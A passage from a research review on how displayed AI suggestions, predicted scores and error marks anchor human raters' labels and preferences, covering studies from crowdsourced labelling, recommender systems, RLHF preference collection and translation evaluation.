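In the table, raters rejected 150 of the 750 right suggestions, an overcorrection rate of 20%, and accepted 160 of the 250 wrong ones, an undercorrection rate of 64%. But unaided raters also got 100 of those 250 questions wrong, so the suggestions caused only 60 of the 160 errors, an over-reliance of 24 percentage points. Every participant in *Bias in the Loop* saw suggestions, so its undercorrection rates can show which review screen works better but not whether raters would have done better without suggestions.

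When raters answer before seeing the AI's output, researchers can count over-reliance and under-reliance case by case. Cases are informative when either the rater's initial answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

| Initial answer | Suggestion | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rater resisted an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
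| Wrong | Right | Right | Rater accepted a correction |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios based on these cases. Relative AI reliance is the number of accepted corrections divided by the number of cases in which the rater was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the number of resisted errors divided by the number of cases in which the rater was right and the AI was wrong. If raters resist 30 wrong suggestions and give in to 20, relative self-reliance is 0.6 and the rate of over-reliance is 0.4.

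Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers define the term differently. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the case-by-case approach and ten that checked only whether people's final answers matched wrong advice. In the second group, a rater who was already wrong before seeing a wrong suggestion and stayed wrong counts as over-relying, even though the suggestion may have had no effect.

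### Why agreement between raters misleads

Many labelling projects have no gold labels and check quality by measuring how often raters agree. This works fairly well when raters make mistakes independently, but seeing the same suggestion can lead them to make the same mistake.

Showing raters a suggestion can increase their agreement by the same amount whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and is so hard that unaided raters are right half the time. Two of them will agree 50% of the time. If both see the same wrong suggestion, and each has a 50% chance of copying it and otherwise answers as before, each will be right only 25% of the time, but they will agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). If the suggestion is right, each will be right 75% of the time, and they will still agree 62.5% of the time.

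Statistics that correct for chance don't solve this. Cohen's kappa, the best known, subtracts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. If each answer is suggested equally often across many such questions, kappa rises from 0 to 0.25, even if every suggestion is wrong.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1993 experiment in which people labelled the parts of speech in English sentences. Their agreement was 92.8% when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Agreement could have risen because the program helped them avoid mistakes or because they all left the same mistakes in its output uncorrected. The paper adds that a suggestion can create false disagreement when it sways only one of two raters.

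Filtering ratings by agreement can make the bias worse. NVIDIA's rule keeps the three closest judgments of each pair. If the raters had all seen the same suggestion, this rule would tend to keep the judgments of those who followed it.

### When the rating is a matter of taste

The anchoring index doesn't require a correct answer, so experimenters can use it to measure the shift even in tasks that have none, such as rating a poem. A randomly chosen score contains no information about the poem, so any shift in ratings toward it is bias.

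For real outputs, the unaided group's answers can serve as the reference. Fowler recommends comparing the distribution of answers between groups when there is no gold standard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did this for subjective labels and found that suggestions moved the distribution toward the model's own. The comparison shows that ratings changed but not which set is better. Fowler's project also included interviews about how people had understood each question, which gave him grounds for preferring one version. Researchers could likewise ask raters why they chose a response and check whether their reasons concern the response or just repeat the model's verdict.

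Another substitute is a blind judge. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, some labels came from people working without a program and others from people correcting a program's output. Where the two differed, someone who had not worked on the sentence ranked them without knowing their source. These judges preferred the labels made without the program in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the program and the type of label. In a preference task, new raters could compare the two responses without seeing the critique. If their choice differed from that of the first raters, the critique may have biased the first raters, or it may have pointed out a subtle but real fault that the new raters missed.

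Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, such as whether the person who asked for help achieved their goal. For advice or a plan, the researcher may have to wait days or weeks to find out. A traveller who has followed an itinerary can judge it better than a rater who spent two minutes reading it, though bad weather may also affect the traveller's opinion of it.

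## Suggested labels that raters review

Raters who review a model's suggested labels often choose labels much closer to the model's than those they would have chosen on their own. The size of the shift varies a lot. In one experiment, it was large enough to change which themes seemed common in a set of conversations. Two recent studies reported almost no shift, but their designs could have missed a large one. All of this research concerns labels for text, tables, images or video, not choices between two AI responses, so we can only infer how it applies to preference data.

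### Labels with no agreed answer

The clearest large effect comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. The study used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had written a list of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus", and raters selected every label that applied to an excerpt. Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt in each condition, and each of the 410 participants worked in only one condition.

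A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The first saw a line that began "Suggested tags:", the second saw the same line with the words "from AI" added, and the third saw the suggested options already highlighted. The researchers counted how many of GPT-4's labels the raters had also chosen, using stricter and looser definitions of what the five raters had decided as a group.

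| Raters who had to choose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen, unaided | Share chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

These figures describe groups, and a majority rule can turn a moderate change in individual choices into a large change in the group's result. If each rater's chance of choosing a label rises from 45% to 70%, the chance that at least three out of five choose it rises from 41% to 84%. Together, the three rows of the table imply that the average unaided rater chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels, and that the average rater who saw them chose between 65% and 78%. The average for individual raters therefore rose by at least 11 percentage points, and probably by much more.

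How the suggestions were displayed mattered most for unanimity. When the options were already highlighted, 38% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five raters, the highest of the three figures. Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference, which counts against the idea that they deferred to AI in particular. But a crowdworker who reads "Suggested tags:" may well guess that a model wrote them, even without being told.

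The shift also made GPT-4 look like a much better labeller. The researchers graded it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the human majority also chose) with recall (the share of the majority's labels that the model also chose). GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided raters and 0.79 against the majority labels of raters who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, and only the human labels had changed. When the researchers instead showed raters suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

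A shift like this can change a study's conclusions. When raters worked without suggestions, a majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. When raters saw GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, a majority applied it to 19, and it tied for second. A health department using the second set of labels might decide to publish more statistics.

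The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. Unaided raters often disagreed with one another, and someone considering 20 labels can easily overlook one they would accept if it were pointed out. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed more with each other (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unaided majority. Both models may have applied the list more thoroughly than the crowdworkers did, or misread it in the same way. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 understood some labels differently from people. On "Health Education & Support", for example, its score was only 0.20 against unaided raters but 0.76 against raters who had seen its suggestions. The experiment had no gold labels to show whether the assisted or unaided labels were more accurate.

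The suggestions did not save time. Raters who saw GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the control group, though this may be because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. Raters in every condition did about equally well on a few questions that tested their understanding of the task, so the suggestions don't seem to have stopped them from reading altogether. But the researchers had picked those questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so they don't measure how carefully raters thought about the ambiguous excerpts.

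### Experts, and the same raters twice

Crowdworkers who are new to a list of 20 labels might be unusually easy to sway. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied four specialists in international policy as they labelled long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels highlighted in the text. Two experts labelled each interview, one unaided and one with GPT-4's labels.

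The experts' average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.44 to 0.72. It rose for all four interviews, by less than 0.1 for one and by nearly 0.5 for another. Some of that variation probably reflects differences between the experts, because different experts labelled the same interview in the two conditions. A statistical test on the individual paragraphs suggested that chance was extremely unlikely to explain the rise, but paragraphs labelled by the same person are not independent, and the study had only four people. The study is reasonable evidence that suggested labels can sway experts, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

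Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert delayed by interruptions. Checking highlighted labels may save more time in an hour-long interview than in a short excerpt. The experts may also have read less closely, and the study can't separate these explanations.

An earlier stage of the same project shows how suggestions may keep raters from thinking of other labels, an effect that acceptance rates don't measure. Before labelling anything, four experts decided what the labels should be. Two of them started with a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, edited it mostly by merging or deleting entries, and agreed on 12. The other two worked unaided and agreed on 27. The pairs read different interviews, which may explain part of the gap. But when all four met to agree on a final list of 20, they included five topics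 that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping. If everyone had started from the model's list, some of these topics might never have come up, and nobody would have recorded a correction.

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same raters labelled one set of social media comments about the housing market unaided, then a second set that already carried a language model's labels. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the raters used the labels in different proportions and combinations.

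Differences between the two sets of comments probably don't explain this, because the model's own labels didn't change in a similar way. Practice still could. By the second round the raters had already labelled an entire dataset, and experience can bring people's labels closer together even without suggestions. Having them label a third set unaided would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the suggestions.

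### Checking a figure against a table

*Bias in the Loop* showed each of its 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with a carbon-emission figure attributed to an AI, and asked them to mark the figure correct or incorrect. Every item had a correct answer, and the evidence was on the screen. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

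The experiment varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- Some raters had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the raters could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

As the researchers predicted, raters who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong figures through. The paper's abstract presents this as a warning about mental shortcuts, but the full results are milder. These raters also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that adjusted for the raters' characteristics. One plausible reason is that having to supply a better number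 made people drop objections they couldn't support.

More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, an error rate far too high for a model in regular use. With a model that is usually right, a typing requirement might look even better, because it discourages needless rejections. But the errors that raters missed would all come from the model, and a model trained on the labels would learn them.

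Raters who had seen three wrong suggestions treated the next seven about the same as raters who had seen three right ones. With roughly 1,400 people in each group, the experiment could have detected a shift of a few percentage points, so any effect of the early errors was probably small, at least in a task of ten items. A model's record may still matter. A wrong suggestion can lower someone's opinion of a model only if they notice the error, and three examples may be too few to change a settled view of AI.

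The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Perhaps it was too small, or too few people expected to win it. The researchers also suggest that the raters were already trying hard and that some tables were too difficult for them, in which case more money wouldn't have helped.

Attitudes to AI did predict performance. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered a short survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right ones. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But attitudes can't be assigned at random, so other differences between sceptical people and the rest may contribute to the pattern.

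This test favoured suspicion, so it doesn't show that companies should hire sceptics. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 55% of wrong ones and 10% of right ones. If four out of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 74% correctly and the enthusiast 70%. If the model is right nine times out of ten, the enthusiast judges about 87% correctly and the sceptic 79%. The sceptic still catches more of the model's mistakes, which may matter more than overall accuracy when the labels will train another model.

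Raters also caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them meant applying the rules for what counts as an emission. Seeing the suggested figure didn't necessarily cause all of these misses, since someone who doesn't understand the rules might have picked the same wrong figure unaided.

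### Small effects and what the studies could have missed

*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) reported a much milder effect. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each one as normal or abnormal (showing a crime, accident or catastrophe). Each person labelled five videos unaided and five with segments that a model had suggested. Six people labelled each of the 30 videos, three with suggestions and three without.

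The suggestions cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146. Agreement between raters rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means identical labels and 0 means no more agreement than chance. To check for bias, the researchers compared each rater's labels with the consensus of all six. The match was 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without.

That comparison could have missed a substantial shift, because half of the votes in the consensus came from people who had seen the suggestions. For example, two of three unaided raters might call a clip of two men shoving each other normal, while the third calls it abnormal. If the model suggests "abnormal" and all three raters who see the suggestion agree, the consensus becomes "abnormal" by four votes to two. The raters whom the model may have swayed then match the consensus perfectly, and two of the unaided raters appear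 to be wrong. A consensus of only unaided raters would have been a better standard, and comparing both groups' labels directly with the suggestions would have been better still.

Another of the study's measures may reflect a shift toward the suggestions. The researchers used an image model to check how neatly the raters' segments separated different kinds of footage, and the average score rose from 0.28 without suggestions to 0.41 with them. They interpreted this as less random variation between raters. But the suggested segments came from a model of the same family, so the score would also rise if raters had moved toward the suggestions. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo are more cautious in a later version of the study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, where they call it a pilot and report only that they observed no large overall shift away from the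 consensus.

The other near-null result comes from *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which built a dataset of hateful posts. Raters judged posts that combined a picture with text. They saw a model's label and explanation for the text alone and for the picture alone, but not for the combination, which they had to judge. To test whether these hints biased the raters, the researchers asked them to label 500 new posts without hints. Agreement was almost the same, with a kappa of 0.59 for posts with hints and 0.57 for posts without.

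Since shared suggestions usually make raters agree more, this is some evidence against a strong influence. But agreement can stay the same even when the suggestions reverse the majority label. If 70% of raters call a post hateful without suggestions and only 30% do with them, two raters chosen at random will agree 58% of the time in both cases. The comparison also used different posts, and the raters had already labelled with suggestions, so they may have carried over some habits.

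Sun and colleagues also point out that agreement reached 0.94 in both conditions after they filtered the data. This is little evidence about bias, because the filter discards posts on which raters disagree and would produce high agreement whether or not the hints biased raters. A better test would use posts whose text and picture are harmless separately but hateful together, which the dataset includes by design. Accurate hints would label both the text and the picture of such a post "not hateful". If the hints bias raters, more raters should miss the hatred when they see the hints.

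### What makes the shift larger

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their main results can't show why one effect is larger than another. Comparisons within a single study are more useful, though there are few of them.

Uncertainty seems to matter more than whether the task is subjective. The raters in *Bias in the Loop* were checking facts, yet they missed most of the errors that involved a difficult rule. For the New York excerpts, GPT-4's score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was 0.81 with or without suggestions, probably because people and the model already agreed about what the label meant. With suggestions, its scores rose by 0.4 or more for several labels on which they had disagreed. "Unmet community needs" was an exception, starting at 0.45 and rising only to 0.55. Still, a suggestion can change people's answers most when they are unsure and would have answered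 differently from the model.

The display matters partly because it determines which answer takes more work. In the video study, raters had to copy a suggested segment into their workspace before using it, so accepting it took some effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, accepting took one click, and some raters had to type a number to disagree. In the New York experiment, pre-highlighted options produced the most unanimity. The hate-speech raters saw only hints about parts of a post and had to reach the final answer themselves. These differences in display would explain the smaller effects in the video and hate-speech studies, but neither study tested a stronger display on the same items.

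None of these studies gave the same items and suggestions to both experts and crowdworkers, so there is no good estimate of how much expertise helps. The policy experts' labels moved clearly toward GPT-4's, which shows that suggestions can sway experts too, at least when the labels are open to interpretation. Experts should have an advantage with errors like the misapplied emission rules, which take specific knowledge to catch. It is less obvious why expertise would help with a label that two experts could reasonably apply differently.

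A more accurate model leaves fewer errors for raters to catch, but raters may also trust it more and so catch a smaller share of them. *Bias in the Loop* found no sign that trust grew over ten items, but a professional rater may see thousands of suggestions from the same model. The video raters reported that some suggestions needed no correction, so part of the small shift in that study may come from suggestions that matched what they would have chosen anyway.

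Skywork AI's process is the closest match among known preference-rating practices. A language model marks responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect before a person compares them. As in *Bias in the Loop*, raters see a verdict in advance. They can also look up the facts. If the results carry over, raters will usually notice when a response marked correct contains a wrong date. They will be much less likely to notice when a legal answer marked correct applies the wrong rule, unless they know that area of law.

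## Displayed scores and predicted ratings

Long before anyone trained language models on ratings, film and shopping sites showed people a model's score and then asked for their own. A recommender system predicts how many stars someone will give a film, displays the prediction, records the person's rating, and uses it to make later predictions. A rater who sees a reward model's score while scoring a chatbot's response is in much the same position. Film ratings have no correct answer, so research on these systems measures how far displayed predictions move the ratings, not whether the ratings get worse.

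*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) tested whether displayed predictions influence ratings on MovieLens, the University of Minnesota's film recommendation site. In one experiment, members re-rated films, and some saw a "prediction" that was their own earlier rating raised or lowered by one point. According to Sami's summary in *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), people repeated their old rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the site showed an accurate prediction. Altered predictions shifted new ratings in the direction of the change. *Good ratings gone bad* (innovations-report, 2003) adds that some ratings changed from negative to positive.

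In another experiment, members rated films for the first time. Some saw predictions that the researchers had skewed up or down, while a control group saw the system's unaltered predictions. Ratings moved toward the skewed predictions, whether the skew was up or down. Members who saw skewed predictions were also less satisfied with the system, so people can sense that a model's scores are poor and still follow them.

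The researchers warned that biased ratings contaminate the data the system learns from, make its predictions look more accurate than they are, and let anyone who can alter the displayed scores manipulate the system. Displaying false scores also slows the self-correction that operators had hoped for, because misled users who come back to enter honest ratings see the false score while they enter them.

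### Random ratings for television and jokes

People who re-rate a film have to remember how much they liked it, so a displayed score might affect their rating only by filling a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, ruled out this explanation by having people rate something they had just seen for the first time. All three experiments used a scale from 1 to 5 stars, with half-stars allowed.

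In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most saw an on-screen prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5. The researchers had picked these numbers and assigned them at random. Some people saw the number before the episode and others just after it, and a control group saw none. Some of those who saw it beforehand also read that the system was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative.

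The second experiment used a working recommender. Each of 197 people first rated shows they knew, and the system then chose an unfamiliar show with a middling predicted rating, between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. People saw that prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes to train the system, then rated 40 more with a prediction beside each. Ten of these predictions were unaltered, and the researchers had shifted the other 30 up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars.

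The last column of this table is the anchoring index.

| What people rated | Displayed rating | Average after high display | Average after low display | Shift per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before | 4.5 or 1.5 | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after | 4.5 or 1.5 | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, "tentative" number shown before | 4.5 or 1.5 | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.08 |
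| Recommended show | Prediction ± 1.5 | +0.40 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | Prediction ± 1.5 | +0.53 | −0.53 | 0.35 |

(For recommended shows and jokes, the averages are distances from the system's true prediction.)

In the joke experiments, larger errors also moved ratings further. Raising the prediction by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 stars left ratings 0.07, 0.28 and 0.53 stars above the true prediction. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the journal article that grew out of these experiments, describes the effect as continuous and linear. The effect kept growing over this range, whereas it should have leveled off if raters simply discarded implausible scores. The altered scores all stayed within the 5-star scale and within 1.5 stars of the true prediction, so a wildly wrong score might still fail to influence raters.

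The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals. With only 30 altered jokes per person, much of that range could be noise.

It isn't clear why jokes produced a bigger shift than television. Television raters spent at least 20 minutes with one episode and rated it, while joke raters rated 40 jokes in a row, each with a number beside it. Preference raters work more like the joke raters, which is a reason to take the larger shift seriously.

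### Up and down

A reward model that scores generously would do more damage if people followed high scores more readily than low ones. In the sitcom experiment, people followed both about equally, relative to how far each score was from the unaided average of 3.22. Displaying 1.5 lowered ratings by 0.44 and displaying 4.5 raised them by only 0.26, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But 1.5 is also further from 3.22 than 4.5 is. As a fraction of the distance to the displayed number, ratings moved 0.26 downward and 0.20 upward.

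For recommended shows, high predictions raised ratings by 0.26 stars compared with the unaided group, and low predictions lowered them by the same amount. About half of these people happened to watch the same comedy. Among them, Adomavicius and colleagues found that high predictions raised ratings compared with those of people who saw an unaltered prediction, but low predictions did not lower them. They attributed this to quirks of the show. Compared with the unaided group, however, ratings of the comedy rose by 0.28 stars after a high prediction and fell by 0.23 after a low one.

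The choice of baseline also affects the results for jokes. The largest alterations raised ratings by 0.73 and lowered them by 0.33 relative to jokes shown with an unaltered prediction. Relative to jokes shown with no prediction, they raised ratings by 0.57 and lowered them by 0.49. Neither baseline is perfect. For example, the jokes without predictions always came last, and only about half the participants rated any of them. The researchers found no reliable difference when they compared each person's response to raised and lowered predictions.

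So these experiments give little reason to expect a model's score to shift ratings more in one direction than the other. Scores from other people may behave differently. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), a large randomised experiment on a social news site, found that a positive earlier rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely, while a negative one prompted users to correct it. Perhaps people feel a duty to defend a comment that a stranger has marked down, but not a sitcom that an algorithm has underrated.

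### What weakens the pull

Warning people that the system was at an early stage cut the shift from 0.70 stars to 0.25, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that people respond to how reliable a system seems, so a displayed score does more than put a number in their minds. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, though the conclusion may well be right. With about 30 people in each group, a gap as large as the one between 0.70 and 0.25 would occur roughly one time in five even if the warning made no difference. Labelling a reward model's scores "experimental" might reduce their influence on raters, but raters would also make less use of correct scores.

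Whether people saw the number before or after the episode made no detectable difference. Ratings shifted by 0.70 stars among those who saw it beforehand and by 0.55 among those who saw it only afterward. Because a number shown afterward could not have changed how people watched the episode, the researchers inferred that it influences people while they are composing their answer. If so, hiding a score until the rater has read the response will not help much as long as the score is on the screen when they choose their own.

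In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), the same group tested several ways of showing a recommendation and found that graphical designs biased later ratings less than numerical ones, although none removed the bias. Part of the reason was what they call scale compatibility, meaning that a "4.5" is easy to carry over into an answer that is also a number of stars. But copying can't explain all of the bias. In a related experiment on songs, the Carlson School, the University of Minnesota's business school, reports that each extra displayed star raised what people were willing to pay by 10–15%, even though a number of stars can't be copied into an amount of money.

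### What this would mean for scored responses

The joke experiment gives a rough idea of how displaying a model's score makes the model look more accurate. When people saw no prediction, their ratings typically differed from the system's prediction by 1.07 stars (the root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight). When they saw the unaltered prediction, the typical difference was 0.99 stars. The system was the same in both cases, though the order of the jokes may account for some of the gap. GPT-4's labels also looked more accurate when researchers compared them with ratings from people who had seen those labels. A developer who tests a reward model against ratings from people who saw its scores will overestimate how well it predicts human preferences.

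Shifts of this size could also affect a choice between two responses. Suppose the responses are equally good, but the reward model's displayed scores put them one star apart. Suppose too that a rater's scores otherwise vary by about one star from response to response, and that the response the rater scores higher wins. With a shift of 0.17 to 0.35 stars per displayed star, the response with the higher displayed score would win 55% to 60% of the time instead of 50%. This estimate extrapolates from ratings of sitcoms and jokes, and it assumes that raters score each response separately. Anchoring was absent in Röseler and colleagues' small study of choices between two alternatives, so raters who only choose A or B might be influenced less, or for other reasons, such as trust in the model.

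### Two correct numbers, two sets of preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how numbers shown to raters during preference collection affected their preferences and the reward learned from those preferences. Raters first learned the scoring rules of a simple game by playing it. They then compared pairs of short clips from the game, in which a vehicle moves across a grid to make a delivery.

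The researchers wanted to know whether they could make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm assumes. The usual formula is the logistic one that Bradley-Terry reward models use, with each clip's partial return in place of its reward. Partial return is the number of points the vehicle collects during the clip. An alternative formula uses regret, which measures how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible play. In a game without chance, it is

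$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total that a perfect player could still score from a given position.

The two can conflict. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so a perfect player would score 45. In clip A, it takes three moves to fetch a coin and ends up six moves from the goal. In clip B, it drives three moves straight toward the goal.

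| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Best score still available | 44 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 − 42 = 3 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return, and clip B has the lower regret. The partial-return formula predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A, while the regret formula predicts about 5%.

In the first experiment, one group of raters saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw only the clips. Each group had about 40 people, who judged 35 to 50 pairs of clips. They answered "Which shows better behavior?" without being told to use the numbers. Showing either number moved raters' choices toward what the matching formula predicts, and both effects were too large to be luck. After looking at their full results, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rejected the explanation that raters had merely learned the scoring rules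 better from the numbers.

Both displays were correct, since the computer calculated them from the game's true scoring rules. They still produced different preferences because each one drew attention to a different way of judging the same clip. Gold labels would not help separate information from bias here, since "better behavior" could be judged either way. The experiment also provides no evidence about over-reliance, because no rater saw a wrong number. Its effect can't be compared with the shifts for television and jokes, because the reported results show how well each formula fitted the choices, not how far ratings moved.

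The researchers then trained a reward function on each group's choices and had a simulated player act on it. They counted how often the player was near-perfect, meaning at least nine-tenths of the way from random play to perfect play. Choices made with a number on the screen produced near-perfect play more often than the control group's choices when the learning algorithm used the formula that matched the number. For partial return, this advantage disappeared once the training sets were large enough.

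### Training raters and rewording the question

Developers can't copy that display exactly, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward, which is what they are trying to learn. So Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two methods that work without the true reward.

In one experiment, ten raters learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten learned neither. All of them then judged the same 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought raters' choices closer to the formula they had been taught. The groups also saw differently worded questions, which may explain some of the effect.

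The learned reward improved after raters were trained in regret but got worse after training in partial return, although those raters had done what they were taught. The researchers blame a weakness in the partial-return formula, which can fail to determine the reward. For example, adding 2 points to every move leaves the difference in score between two clips of equal length unchanged, so the raters' choices fit the new reward just as well. But moving now earns a point instead of costing one, so the best plan is to drive around forever and never deliver anything. The worse reward after partial-return training contradicts the researchers' conclusion that all the training experiments led to better learned rewards.

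A follow-up tested whether training carries over to another game. People learned a formula in the delivery game, then judged clips from a spaceship game with different scoring. Training in partial return still shifted their choices, but training in regret did not. The regret-trained raters reported more trouble concentrating, and their choices had less room to shift because untrained raters already followed the regret formula fairly closely. Oddly, the learned reward improved in both groups, even though regret training had no measurable effect on choices. These small improvements deserve little weight, because each group had only ten people and the learned rewards were not tested statistically.

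The easiest method was to change the question. A control group of nine was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group of nine "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third group of nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices slightly toward partial return, and the one about decision-making moved them toward regret, though the shift toward regret could easily be due to chance. In both cases, the learned reward was better than the control group's.

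The researchers repeated this in a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, so a clip can show a bad decision that happens to end well. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make raters count lucky outcomes. It had no reliable effect in that direction and instead moved choices toward regret, which ignores luck. A developer who rewords a question may therefore change the ratings without knowing in which direction.

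Partial return and regret differ only when behaviour spans several steps. Developers mostly treat a chatbot's response as one step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two formulas are then largely the same. They expect their methods to matter more for longer tasks, such as conversations with many turns.

### Expressing a preference or changing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people turn their underlying reward into choices without changing the reward itself. This distinction is clear in the delivery game because the researchers set the points, taught them to everyone, and could check whether the learned reward led to a high score. But they still had to assume that raters wanted what the points rewarded.

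It is much harder to distinguish revealing a rater's view from shaping it when a task has no points. Suppose a rater compares two conversations with an AI tutor. In one, the tutor immediately gives a student the answer to a physics problem. In the other, it asks questions until the student is close to solving the problem alone. A rater asked "Which has better immediate outcomes?" would favour the first conversation, but one asked "Which reflects better decision-making?" may favour the second. In the game, the answers to both questions depend on the same scoring rules, so an algorithm that knows which question the raters answered can in principle infer those rules. With the tutor, there may be no such rules to infer. A rater who has never considered whether quick answers matter more than learning forms a view when asked, and the wording of the question influences that view.

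In the recommender experiments, ratings shifted about as much when viewers saw the number after the episode as before it, and less when the display did not resemble the answer scale. Both findings suggest that the number changes how people report an experience they have already had. The number also affected what people would pay for songs, which suggests that it changes how much they value the item as well.

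Raters may hold back their real preferences for other reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. Their choices reflected how they thought the AI should act, but a reward model would learn them as evidence of which response they liked.

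An experiment could at least partly separate changes in what raters want from changes in how they use the rating scale. Raters would first judge responses shown with randomly altered scores. Some weeks later, they would see the same responses without scores and choose which they would use for a task of their own. If the altered scores had only changed how raters used the scale, those scores should no longer predict their choices. If the scores still predicted them, either the scores had changed what raters wanted or raters were remembering their earlier answers. Adding a group that saw the scores but gave no ratings the first time could help distinguish these explanations.

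## Drafts, marked errors and critiques

Some displayed outputs do only part of the rater's job, unlike a suggested label or predicted score, which is a finished answer. An error mark shows where to look, a critique names a possible fault, and a draft supplies wording to start from. The rater still chooses the score or finishes the text. But a rater with a few minutes can't check every sentence of a long response with equal care, and marks and comments change which sentences get the most attention. They therefore affect which faults the rater finds and what score they give. In the lease example, a true remark about the notice period drew the rater away from the more serious error.

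Most of the measurements come from machine translation, where professional translators judge or correct a system's output.

### Error marks shown before scoring

For *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2025) hired 21 professional translators to judge English-to-German translations. In the usual procedure, raters mark each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error, then score the segment (18 words on average) from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, GPT-4 had already marked the errors it found. Raters could delete, change or add marks, then scored the segment without seeing a suggested score.

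| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Reported time per mark | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |

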